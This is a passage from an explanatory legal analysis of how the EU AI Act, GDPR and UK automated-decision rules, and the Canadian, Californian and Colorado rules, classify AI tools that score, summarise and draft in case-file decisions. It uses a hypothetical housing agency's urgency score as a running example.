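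This approach avoids having to predict how staff will behave, which the experiments in hiring and lending suggest would be very difficult. Its drawback is that an office cannot get a ranking into a lighter legal category by supervising it carefully.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if its task fits any one of four descriptions, on the reasoning that a tool confined to such a task does not normally materially influence the decision. The provider does not have to show separately that the tool is safe. However, the European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

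#### Narrow procedural tasks

A tool may be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is a tool that scans the documents in visa files, makes them searchable, sorts them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates.

The visa tool would lose its exemption if it hid documents, ranked them based on an evaluation, labelled them "useful" or "less useful", or suggested next steps. At the housing agency, filing the locked-out woman's bank statements under "income" would be procedural, but marking her doctor's letter "less useful" would be a judgement about the evidence and would give a busy reviewer a reason to skip the page about her insulin.

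Some recruitment tools are close comparisons. A tool that checks lawyers' bar membership numbers against an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is also exempt. The exemption no longer applies if the tool selects the qualifications itself, because it then helps determine who can get the job.

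#### Improving finished work

Another exemption covers tools that improve the result of a completed human activity. The tool may clarify a decision or point out contradictions in it, but may not replace it with a materially different one. For example, the exemption covers correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision, but not adding a legal ground that the official did not state.

The Commission applies this exemption to a potentially valuable court tool that, after a judge has drafted a judgment, compares it with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not seem to address. The tool must not suggest answers or assess anyone's credibility. A similar tool for housing cases could point out that a reviewer's refusal does not mention the doctor's letter. The reviewer might then reverse the decision, but would do so after reading the letter.

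#### Finding patterns in past decisions

A tool may also look for patterns in completed decisions, or for decisions that depart from them. The recital's example is software that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. At the housing agency, a similar tool might find that one team refuses people staying with friends twice as often as another team does.

The tool must not propose outcomes for live cases or work out criteria from old decisions and apply them to new ones. If it finds an anomaly, a person has to review the evidence properly before changing the original decision. The Commission therefore expects the tool to flag the discrepancy and give information about it.

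#### Preparing for an assessment

The last exemption covers preparatory tasks done before the assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files. Under it, a tool may give an official general information but may not produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

The Commission would probably exempt a tool that points benefits officials to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance. In its examples, a chatbot that gives case handlers facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, but one that answers their legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits is high-risk, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

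Classification is difficult because a tool may need to analyse a case to know which provisions are relevant to it. The guidance on courts is clearer. It treats searching a database by keyword or broad area of law as ordinary retrieval, but selecting precedents by analysing the facts of the case as high-risk. A benefits office could reasonably apply the same distinction.

### Summaries and drafts

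The European Commission is fairly lenient towards tools that summarise. Under point 5(a), it exempts a tool that only summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant, provided the case handler was present and can check the result.

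In asylum and visa cases, a tool can transcribe or translate interviews and produce "neutral summaries" without losing the exemption. It loses the exemption if it adds something the applicant did not say, assesses their credibility or connects their statements to the legal test. It might stay exempt if it wrote that the applicant "gave two dates for her arrest", but probably not if it wrote that she "gave inconsistent evidence on a central issue".

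All three disqualifying features concern what a tool adds, not what it leaves out, although an omission can change a decision just as easily, as the summary without the insulin showed. The Commission is stricter with tools that organise files. Its visa tool may not hide documents and its asylum filing tool may not omit any items, whereas a summary has to omit most of its source.

A provider could reasonably answer that a summary which omits an important fact is not neutral, and that the official must check the source anyway. But the draft does not define "neutral", and a reviewer with five minutes may not know which pages are relevant until they have read them. The exemption also depends on how the provider intends people to use the tool, so it does not lapse each time a summary is poor or a reviewer skips the reports. If the agency's instructions told reviewers to rely on the summary alone,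 the agency might be changing the tool's intended purpose, with the consequences set out in Article 25.

The rules are stricter for courts. Transcribing a hearing falls outside point 8(a), but the Commission warns that this could change if an AI system then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments for the judge. A tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects of retrieved sources and summarises them is likely to be high-risk. Summarising published judgments in a public database is exempt.

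The classification of a drafting tool depends largely on whether the judge or the tool did the reasoning. A system that analyses the facts and submissions and then drafts a judgment, or only the part giving reasons, is covered by point 8(a). The Commission finds no exemption for a tool that drafts decisions in small claims, even if it works from structured data and standard templates, because its output is so close to the decision. A tool that proofreads a judgment the judge has written is exempt. This broadly matches the distinction between an AI tool that words a reviewer's reasons and one that supplies them.

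### Profiling and combined systems

A listed tool that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task would otherwise be exempt. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, and the woman's urgency score clearly meets it.

According to the European Commission, profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age or height does not necessarily profile them. Using personal data is therefore not enough by itself. Translating the woman's letter uses a great deal of personal data but does not evaluate her. A summary that keeps to the file's contents is probably similar, but one that describes her as "unlikely to engage with support" has begun to evaluate her.

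Profiling removes the exemptions for uses listed in Annex III, but it does not add a use to that list. A shop that predicts which customers will buy shoes is profiling them, but that alone does not make its system high-risk.

The person profiled may also be a member of staff. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The pattern-finding exemption might have applied, but profiling the recruiters rules it out. The same could happen when an organisation uses AI to study its reviewers' overrides, particularly if the tool assesses individual reviewers.

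#### Tools made of several parts

The Commission treats modules as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. This also applies to agentic systems, in which AI components take linked actions.

One example from the courts is a system that extracts facts from similar claims and groups them, finds earlier decisions, and suggests text for the new decision. The extraction and grouping would be preparatory on their own, but the combined system is high-risk.

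An AI module and software that is not AI can also form a high-risk system together, even if neither is high-risk alone. In a border control example, an AI module calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay, without identifying anyone. An ordinary rules engine then uses these statistics to flag named travellers for extra checks. The same reasoning might apply to a spreadsheet rule that sorts housing applications by AI-generated labels, even if the team leader who wrote the rule thinks of it as office administration.

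A component can keep its exemption if it is separable from the high-risk system and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case. This is hard to meet when one module's output becomes the next module's input.

### The housing tool, function by function

The table applies the draft guidelines to the invented agency's tool, treating each function as a separate product. Point 5(a) is assumed to cover every function, because each helps the agency deal with applications for housing support.

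| Function | Possible exemption | Does it profile people? | Likely result on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicates | Narrow procedural task | No | Exempt if it marks exact duplicates and hides nothing |
| Translation | Narrow procedural or preparatory task | No | Exempt |
| Summary | Narrow procedural or preparatory task | No, if it only reports what is in the file | Probably exempt if it is neutral and the reviewer must check the source |
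| Urgency score | None | Yes | High-risk |
| Draft reply written before the reviewer decides | None, because it proposes an outcome | Possibly | High-risk |
| Letter written from the reviewer's decision and reasons | Improving finished work | No | Probably exempt if it adds no reasons |

The agency bought a single tool that translates the application, summarises it, scores it and drafts a reply, and the reviewer sees the results together. Under the Commission's approach, the whole tool is high-risk, including the translation. Translation could remain exempt if the agency ran it as a separate service and only reviewers read its output.

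The European Commission exempts translation because it is an unavoidable step and does not decide whether someone is eligible. This is the least satisfying result, because a mistake such as "moved out" for "locked out" could still change the outcome of a case. The agency would therefore have good reason to test its translations whatever their legal category.

The agency could remove the score and the early draft in the hope that the rest of the tool would be exempt. It would then need another way to choose which applications to review, and a lottery would miss many more urgent ones than the score does. High-risk status is therefore a reason to test the score properly rather than remove it.

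### What a provider must document and register

A provider that claims an exemption has to record its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. The European Commission expects the record to describe:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the use is on the Annex III list
- which exemption applies, and why
- why the system does not profile people.

For a translation tool, it would be useful to record that the tool translates whole documents, produces no scores or recommendations, and sends nothing to another system that produces them. The statement "A caseworker makes all decisions" would give readers very little information.

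The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database and, on request, give the assessment to a *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces these rules. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before buying. The housing agency could also ask the software company for the assessment and compare it with how reviewers would actually use the tool. These duties come from the May draft, which predates the amending regulation adopted in July. The amendments simplify documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a provider should work from the amended text.

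This record is important because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or deployer of an exempt system. Article 26, which sets deployers' duties for matters such as human oversight, would not apply to the housing agency's use of an exempt summary tool, though data protection law still would.

### Are the exemptions too narrow, or too easy to claim?

A software company might object that the narrow reading classifies modest tools as high-risk. Marking a few documents "useful" in a 300-page bundle could help a reviewer find the doctor's letter, and a chatbot that explains the rules on care benefits could prevent mistakes. If high-risk duties make such tools too expensive, small authorities may keep slower methods that are no more accurate.

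The Commission replies that the rules do not prohibit these tools and that exceptions to safeguards for fundamental rights should be narrow. This argument is persuasive for scores and recommendations, where an error can affect thousands of files. It is weaker for a tool that highlights a few pages and leaves the rest visible, and the final guidelines could usefully say more about when highlighting counts as evaluation. The Commission's reading is also less strict than it first appears, because it exempts many summaries and translations that can change a decision.

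Self-assessment is a worry because the provider decides whether its own product is exempt, and saves money if it is. The provider may also know little about the office that will use the product. A company could honestly describe its summary tool as an aid for reviewers who read the whole file, then sell it to an agency that gives reviewers five minutes per file.

The European Commission points to safeguards. Registration makes exempt systems traceable, and market surveillance authorities can examine a classification, order the provider to correct it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These powers may deter blatant evasion, but an authority needs staff and some reason to look at a particular tool. A short database entry may not reveal how an office uses the tool, the problem Das and colleagues found with Canada's register.

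Critics have raised a similar objection to the Act's rules for the most powerful AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the heaviest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims. The letter is not about case files, but the argument carries over well. A regulator could learn more about an exempt summary tool by watching ten reviewers use it than by rereading the provider's description.

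### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

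The guidelines are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026, according to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). The Commission published a draft in May and gave people until 23 June to comment, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports. It later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, so the draft's examples could still change.

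According to the European Commission's draft, the high-risk duties generally apply to systems already in use before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly. Organisations should check this date against the amended Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the housing agency could not keep an old urgency score exempt indefinitely.

From 2 December 2027, some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, these deployers will have to use it and send the results to their market surveillance authority.

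## Judging whether a person or the system made the decision

The housing agency's software supplier has to classify its tool under the AI Act before anyone uses it. Data protection law applies later, to what happened in a particular person's case. Under that law, whether a person or the system made the decision depends on what staff did with the AI output before the decision took effect, whatever the supplier intended.

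In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based entirely on automated processing, such as profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under both versions, an organisation that says its staff made a decision must be able to show that they did.

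### The SCHUFA judgment

In the leading European case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a credit score. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan from how people with similar characteristics have behaved, and sells the resulting score to lenders and other companies.

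OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. Public bodies that use AI on case files often offer much the same defence.

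The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision can ask whoever made it for meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information. The lender would have to, but couldn't, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the CJEU accepted this argument.

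The Court set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It found that the score met all three. According to the legal commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the Court relied on the fact that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court therefore considered it too restrictive to treat only the bank's refusal as the decision and the score as a preparatory step. Under the resulting test, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

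The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a high refusal rate does not prove that the score determined the decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If it would have refused 90 of them anyway because their incomes were too low, the score changed the outcome in only seven cases. A better check is to look at applicants with poor scores and good incomes. If the bank refuses nearly all of them too, the score probably determines the outcome.

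The judgment also leaves some doubt about organisations that score people themselves. If the housing agency runs its own urgency score, it makes the decision and has the information about how the score works, so the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court does not arise. But the Court's other reason, that the score largely determined the outcome, still applies. If the software company instead calculates the scores and sends them to the agency, the case looks much more like SCHUFA, and the company might be making automated decisions itself.

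### How courts and regulators have applied it

The CJEU left national courts to establish how strongly a lender relied on the score. Two years later, German courts were divided, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, and the Wiesbaden court had still not given final judgment in OQ's case.

Three regional courts ruled against SCHUFA. The Bamberg court relied on letters from banks, and on the fact that companies pay for the score, to infer that it was clearly a determining factor. It awarded the claimant €1,000 and barred SCHUFA from producing that person's score solely by automated means. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. SCHUFA failed to do so, and the court awarded €3,000 for several violations. The Leipzig court went furthest, requiring only an abstract risk that the score would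 determine a decision. SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three judgments.

Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich instead required specific proof that the score had determined the decision in question, and dismissed claims that lacked it. They pointed out that German rules on consumer credit require lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets.

The higher courts are right that a court should not assume every bank ignores those rules. But an applicant with a short refusal letter can seldom prove how the bank reached its decision, and SCHUFA may not know either. The bank has the best evidence, but claimants have so far sued only SCHUFA. Bayreuth's approach seems fairer to applicants, since it lets them use their refusals as initial evidence, which SCHUFA can then rebut. German legislators were preparing a specific legal basis for credit scores, which could make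 some of this argument unnecessary.

Regulators can investigate a process directly. The data protection blog datenschutz-notizen describes a September 2025 ruling by the Austrian Data Protection Authority on an online application to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed what happened in that minute and found that no person had taken part. The decisive factor was a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

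The authority found that both companies had made automated decisions that contributed to the customer's rejection. It accepted that the supplier needed its automated check to enter into contracts, but reprimanded it for telling the customer too little. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no explicit consent and no legislation authorising the decision, so the authority banned it from using the customer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without consent.

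This case was easy to classify because the process involved no people. It is harder to judge an office where an employee opens each file for ten seconds and clicks "approve". UK legislation now includes a test for such cases.

### The UK test since February 2026

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Meaningful human involvement means that a person with authority and understanding really took part. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

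The ICO, the regulator, gives its interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft that uses "ADM" to mean solely automated decisions with significant effects. Approving or refusing housing support has a legal effect, so either decision counts as significant. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), covers only decisions with adverse effects.

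#### When software makes a decision

The ICO interprets "decision" broadly, as a conclusion that is reached after some analysis and may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a rule that a person has set is not making a decision. For example, a till that rejects a payment card is applying the shop's earlier choice about which cards to accept. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a judgement about someone when it uses their rental history, landlord ratings and behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive property.

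If a housing agency's software sets aside applications from outside the agency's district, the agency has made the decision. But if a manager tells staff to read the 2,000 files with the highest scores, the manager has decided only how many files they read, and the tool's evaluation of each applicant determines which files those are.

#### What the reviewer has to do

The draft has five criteria for meaningful human involvement. At the housing agency, they would mean that the reviewer:

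- assesses the case at a point when the assessment can still affect the outcome, so before the agency sends a refusal
- can influence the outcome, which a reviewer cannot do if all the emergency rooms have already gone to higher-ranked applicants
- has the discretion and authority to change the decision, without needing a manager's permission that never comes
- has enough training to understand the score's logic, limitations and risks, such as its poor handling of Portuguese
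- takes account of the relevant information, including the doctor's letter.

The ICO says reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and organisations should record how the reviewer was involved. The criteria are not a complete list, and the draft mostly uses "should", which the ICO reserves for good practice. Missing one criterion may not automatically make a decision solely automated. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements, one of which is that a person has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while that person can still change it. A review after the refusal has taken effect is therefore too late.

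Designing a score does not count as human involvement in the decisions it later produces, because the experts finish their work long before those decisions and cannot alter any particular one. Typing someone's details into a system that then makes the decision does not count either. But a person can rely on automated data and still make the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

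Profiling calls for more care because reviewers may find it difficult to explain or challenge. An HR manager can ask an employee whether they were late on Tuesday, but a housing reviewer who sees an urgency score of 41 may not know which facts produced it, and so may not know where to start challenging it.

#### Why spot checks are not enough

An organisation might have staff read a sample of the files they would otherwise leave to the tool. The ICO says ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks still have no meaningful human involvement.

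If the housing agency reads a 5% sample of the 8,000 files outside its top 2,000, it reads 400 and leaves 7,600 unread. If the sample contains few urgent cases, the agency has good evidence that the score works well on average. But the legal test applies to each decision, and a reviewer who reads someone else's file has not taken part in the decision about the locked-out woman. The agency should still take the sample to estimate how many urgent files the ranking misses.

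### Whether the guidance is final

The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter expected a final version that summer (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026), but the ICO's timetable of forthcoming guidance, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026". The contents page of the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming".

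Article 22A is binding, whatever happens to the draft. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027. It will carry more weight than guidance, because courts must take it into account where relevant and the regulator must have regard to it when enforcing the law.

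The regulator was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn. On 8 October it asked for views by 20 November on AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO had taken a new legal form on 30 September, when a board replaced the single commissioner, but the regulator's role and powers did not change, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

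### Employers who thought they were only getting support

The ICO's clearest evidence on how organisations misjudge their own tools comes from recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* gives the dates as March 2025 to January 2026.

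The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers told the regulator their tools supported decisions and did not make them. The tools typically analysed written applications or skills tests and gave each candidate a score for "fit". Employers required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. They argued that this was meaningful human involvement.

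The ICO found that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applicants. The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. They either approved the tool's rejections without considering them or did not intervene at all.

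#### The red, amber and green case

In the ICO's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see everyone's label and answers, and was trained to review all the scores. But the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated decisions.

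Suppose there are 300 candidates, of whom 40 are green, 60 amber and 200 red. The manager carefully reads the answers of all the green candidates and 20 of the amber ones, then rejects everyone else. Only 60 candidates received meaningful consideration, even though the employer can truthfully report that a manager with full authority and full access made all 300 decisions. The 200 red candidates did not receive it, and by the same reasoning neither did the 40 unread amber ones, so 80% of the decisions were solely automated.

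The successful candidates are the ones whose answers the manager reads, so an employer that checks its process by looking at the people it hired will find thorough human review in every file.

The ICO contrasts this with an employer whose tool also ranks candidates by suitability. The recruiter goes through everyone's scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and decides whether to progress or reject each person. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. The only important difference between the two cases is what the recruiter does with the lowest-ranked candidates.

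A quick rejection can be acceptable. If a hospital needs a registered nurse and a candidate has no registration, a manager can see this in seconds and reject them for a reason the employer chose in advance. The ICO acknowledges that employers may use software to filter candidates by specific criteria like this. But a manager would have to read the candidate's answers to know whether to agree with a red label for "poor fit".

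#### How common the problem is

The study covers too few employers to show how common such decisions are across the economy, and surveys don't make this clear either. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making solely automated decisions in 2024, though the figure was 10% among large firms. But in a separate survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals, 37% said they had fully automated rejections.

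Some of this gap is to be expected, because the surveys asked different people about different things. But the ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and suggests that the 1% figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. A more worrying possibility, based on the ICO's own recruitment study, is that organisations may be counting any involvement as meaningful. Of organisations using AI, 84% say they check automated outputs, but this figure does not show whether they check the output about every person.

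### Thresholds in Canada, California and Colorado

The British and European rules stop applying once a person is sufficiently involved. Some North American rules still apply if a system influences the decision, even when a person decides carefully.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so it still applies when an officer makes the final decision. The human involvement it requires depends on the system's likely impact, which departments rate from level I to IV using a questionnaire. A system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

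California's privacy regulator chose a narrower threshold. Its regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped this. A business falls outside the final rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test closely resembles the ICO's. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

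Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before that law took full effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the signing date as the effective date, so readers could easily assume the duties have already started.

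The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect its outcome. It can do this by ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

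Colorado's legislators tried to distinguish in law between tools that help staff draft and tools that influence decisions. They excluded tools that staff use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review, as well as routine triage and workflow management that does not materially influence who gets a service. The law would probably cover the housing agency's urgency score but not its translation, much as under the AI Act exemptions. As with those exemptions, a summarising tool can be excluded even if its summary leaves out the insulin.

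Colorado's law also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a tool that flags benefit claims for signs of fraud. The European Commission, however, treats such a tool as high-risk.

Colorado's law can still apply to a score that a person has carefully reviewed. After an adverse outcome, it gives people a chance to have "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable. Its definition of this review is usefully stricter than the ICO's in one respect, because the reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output". A housing reviewer would have to read the doctor's letter, not only the AI summary of it.

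### One low-ranked file under each test

The locked-out woman's file is at position 3,200, and if new applications keep arriving at the same rate, staff will never reach it. The table does not cover whether each set of rules would apply to this agency.

| Rules | What brings a case within them | Nobody opens the file | A reviewer reads the whole file and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 and SCHUFA | The decision draws strongly on a score | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
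| UK, Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Canada | The system assists or replaces an official's judgement | Covered | Covered if the score assisted the reviewer |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered if the lack of a reply amounts to a denial | Not covered |
| Colorado | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Probably covered from January 2027 | Covered only if the score still affected the outcome |

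The main difficulty is whether leaving a file unread counts as a decision. The agency could argue that it has refused the woman nothing and has simply not reached her yet. That would be a good answer if staff were going to read every file by Friday and nobody needed a room before then, but not if the agency knows that staff never read files at position 3,200.

The ICO's broad definition makes the agency's argument harder to defend. The score of 41 is a conclusion about the woman, based on an analysis of her application, and it determines whether staff open the file. The draft guidance has no example about a queue, though, and the final version could usefully include one. In the EU, the GDPR's introductory text also suggests a broad reading, because it says that a decision "may include a measure".

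If there is a decision, its significance depends on the applicant. A two-week delay could put the woman in hospital, but someone with a safe place to stay may hardly notice it. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can accurately separate the people who will be seriously affected from those who will not. The housing agency cannot do this because it would already have to know which files were urgent.

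The North American rules are harder to apply to a file that nobody has read, because they mostly assume that somebody eventually decides. California's rules cover decisions that result in providing or denying housing, so a business that leaves an application unread could say it has done neither. Canada's level III requires a person to make the final decision, but a department that never makes one has not obviously broken the rule. Colorado gives an organisation 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the system's role in it, but it is unclear when that period would start for an application that is still waiting.

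Most of these rules would not cover the agency. Canada's directive does not bind a city or province, and California's regulations apply to businesses. Colorado's law covers essential government services, but its duties apply to "a person doing business in Colorado". A contractor that scores applications for a public agency would probably have those duties, but the agency would need legal advice on whether it does too.

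#### If someone opens the file for ten seconds

Now suppose the agency tells staff to open every file. A reviewer opens the woman's file, sees "41, not urgent", scrolls past the scans and clicks "no further action". The reviewer has authority, training and access to all the documents, and acts before any letter goes out.

She still fails the ICO's last criterion because she has not taken the relevant information into account. Her case is almost identical to the glance at a red candidate, so the UK rules would probably treat the decision as solely automated. The German courts would look for evidence of how strongly the decision drew on the score, and the agency's records could provide it. If staff spent ten seconds on each low-ranked file and agreed with the score in 7,990 cases out of 8,000, the agency would struggle to show that they had considered anything besides the score.

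A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence that the system made the decision when staff have had time to read the files. Reviewers who spend five minutes on each file and agree with an excellent tool 95% of the time may be doing what the law requires. The ICO's criteria set no minimum reading time or override rate.

### Whether reading every file removes the benefit

Organisations may seem to gain nothing from a ranking tool if they have to read every file to show that a person decided. The ICO accepts part of this objection, recognising that such tools make recruitment faster and necessarily reduce human involvement because they are meant to reduce human labour.

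Its answer is that employers can make sure a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, in which case the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. Or they can let the system decide and apply the safeguards in Article 22C, which include letting the candidate challenge the outcome. They cannot let the tool decide on low-scoring candidates and then claim that a manager did. This is reasonable because UK law, unlike EU law, no longer generally prohibits solely automated decisions.

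Reading everything may also take less time than the objection suggests. The employer with 300 candidates left 240 of them without proper consideration. Spending two minutes on each of those candidates' answers would take eight hours, about one working day. The tool could still rank the candidates, so that the manager reached the strongest first and could invite them to interview sooner.

At five minutes each, the housing agency's other 8,000 files would take about 667 hours a month, roughly the work of four or five more full-time reviewers. If the agency cannot hire them, it has to accept that the tool is making some of its decisions.

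That option is not open to everyone. UK law restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data, a group of sensitive types of information that includes health. According to the ICO, an organisation may make them only if one of these applies:

- the decision rests entirely on the person's explicit consent
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and a condition of substantial public interest applies
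- the law requires or authorises the decision, and a condition of substantial public interest applies.

The housing score would use health information if it considered the doctor's letter. A public agency might be able to rely on the last of these grounds, since the law often requires it to decide whether someone qualifies for housing help, but it would have to establish this before switching the tool on. A private employer whose tool detects candidates' disabilities from their answers would find it harder to rely on that ground. The EU has a similar restriction.

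The agency could avoid the restriction by keeping health information out of the score. That would make the tool easier to justify in law but worse at finding people like the locked-out woman, whose case is urgent mainly because of her insulin. The agency would do better to let the score use the doctor's letter, if it can establish a legal ground, or to send every application that mentions a medical need to a reviewer regardless of its score.

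## Setting up staff review of each file

Suppose the housing agency sends every application that mentions a medical need to a reviewer, regardless of its score. The locked-out woman's file now reaches someone. Whether that person notices the mention of insulin depends on the agency's earlier choices about who reviews files, what they see first, how long they have and what they must write down. Each choice takes time or money, and busy staff can end up clicking through most safeguards without careful review.

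### What the law requires and what regulators add

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act divide responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

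- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. In the housing example, the software company has to build the override button, and the agency has to assign someone who knows the housing rules and is allowed to press it.

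The Act sets no minimum reading time and does not require reviewers to form their own view first. Its provision on automation bias is also rather weak, because people who know about a bias may still not resist it. In Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring and lending experiment, professionals followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them about it.

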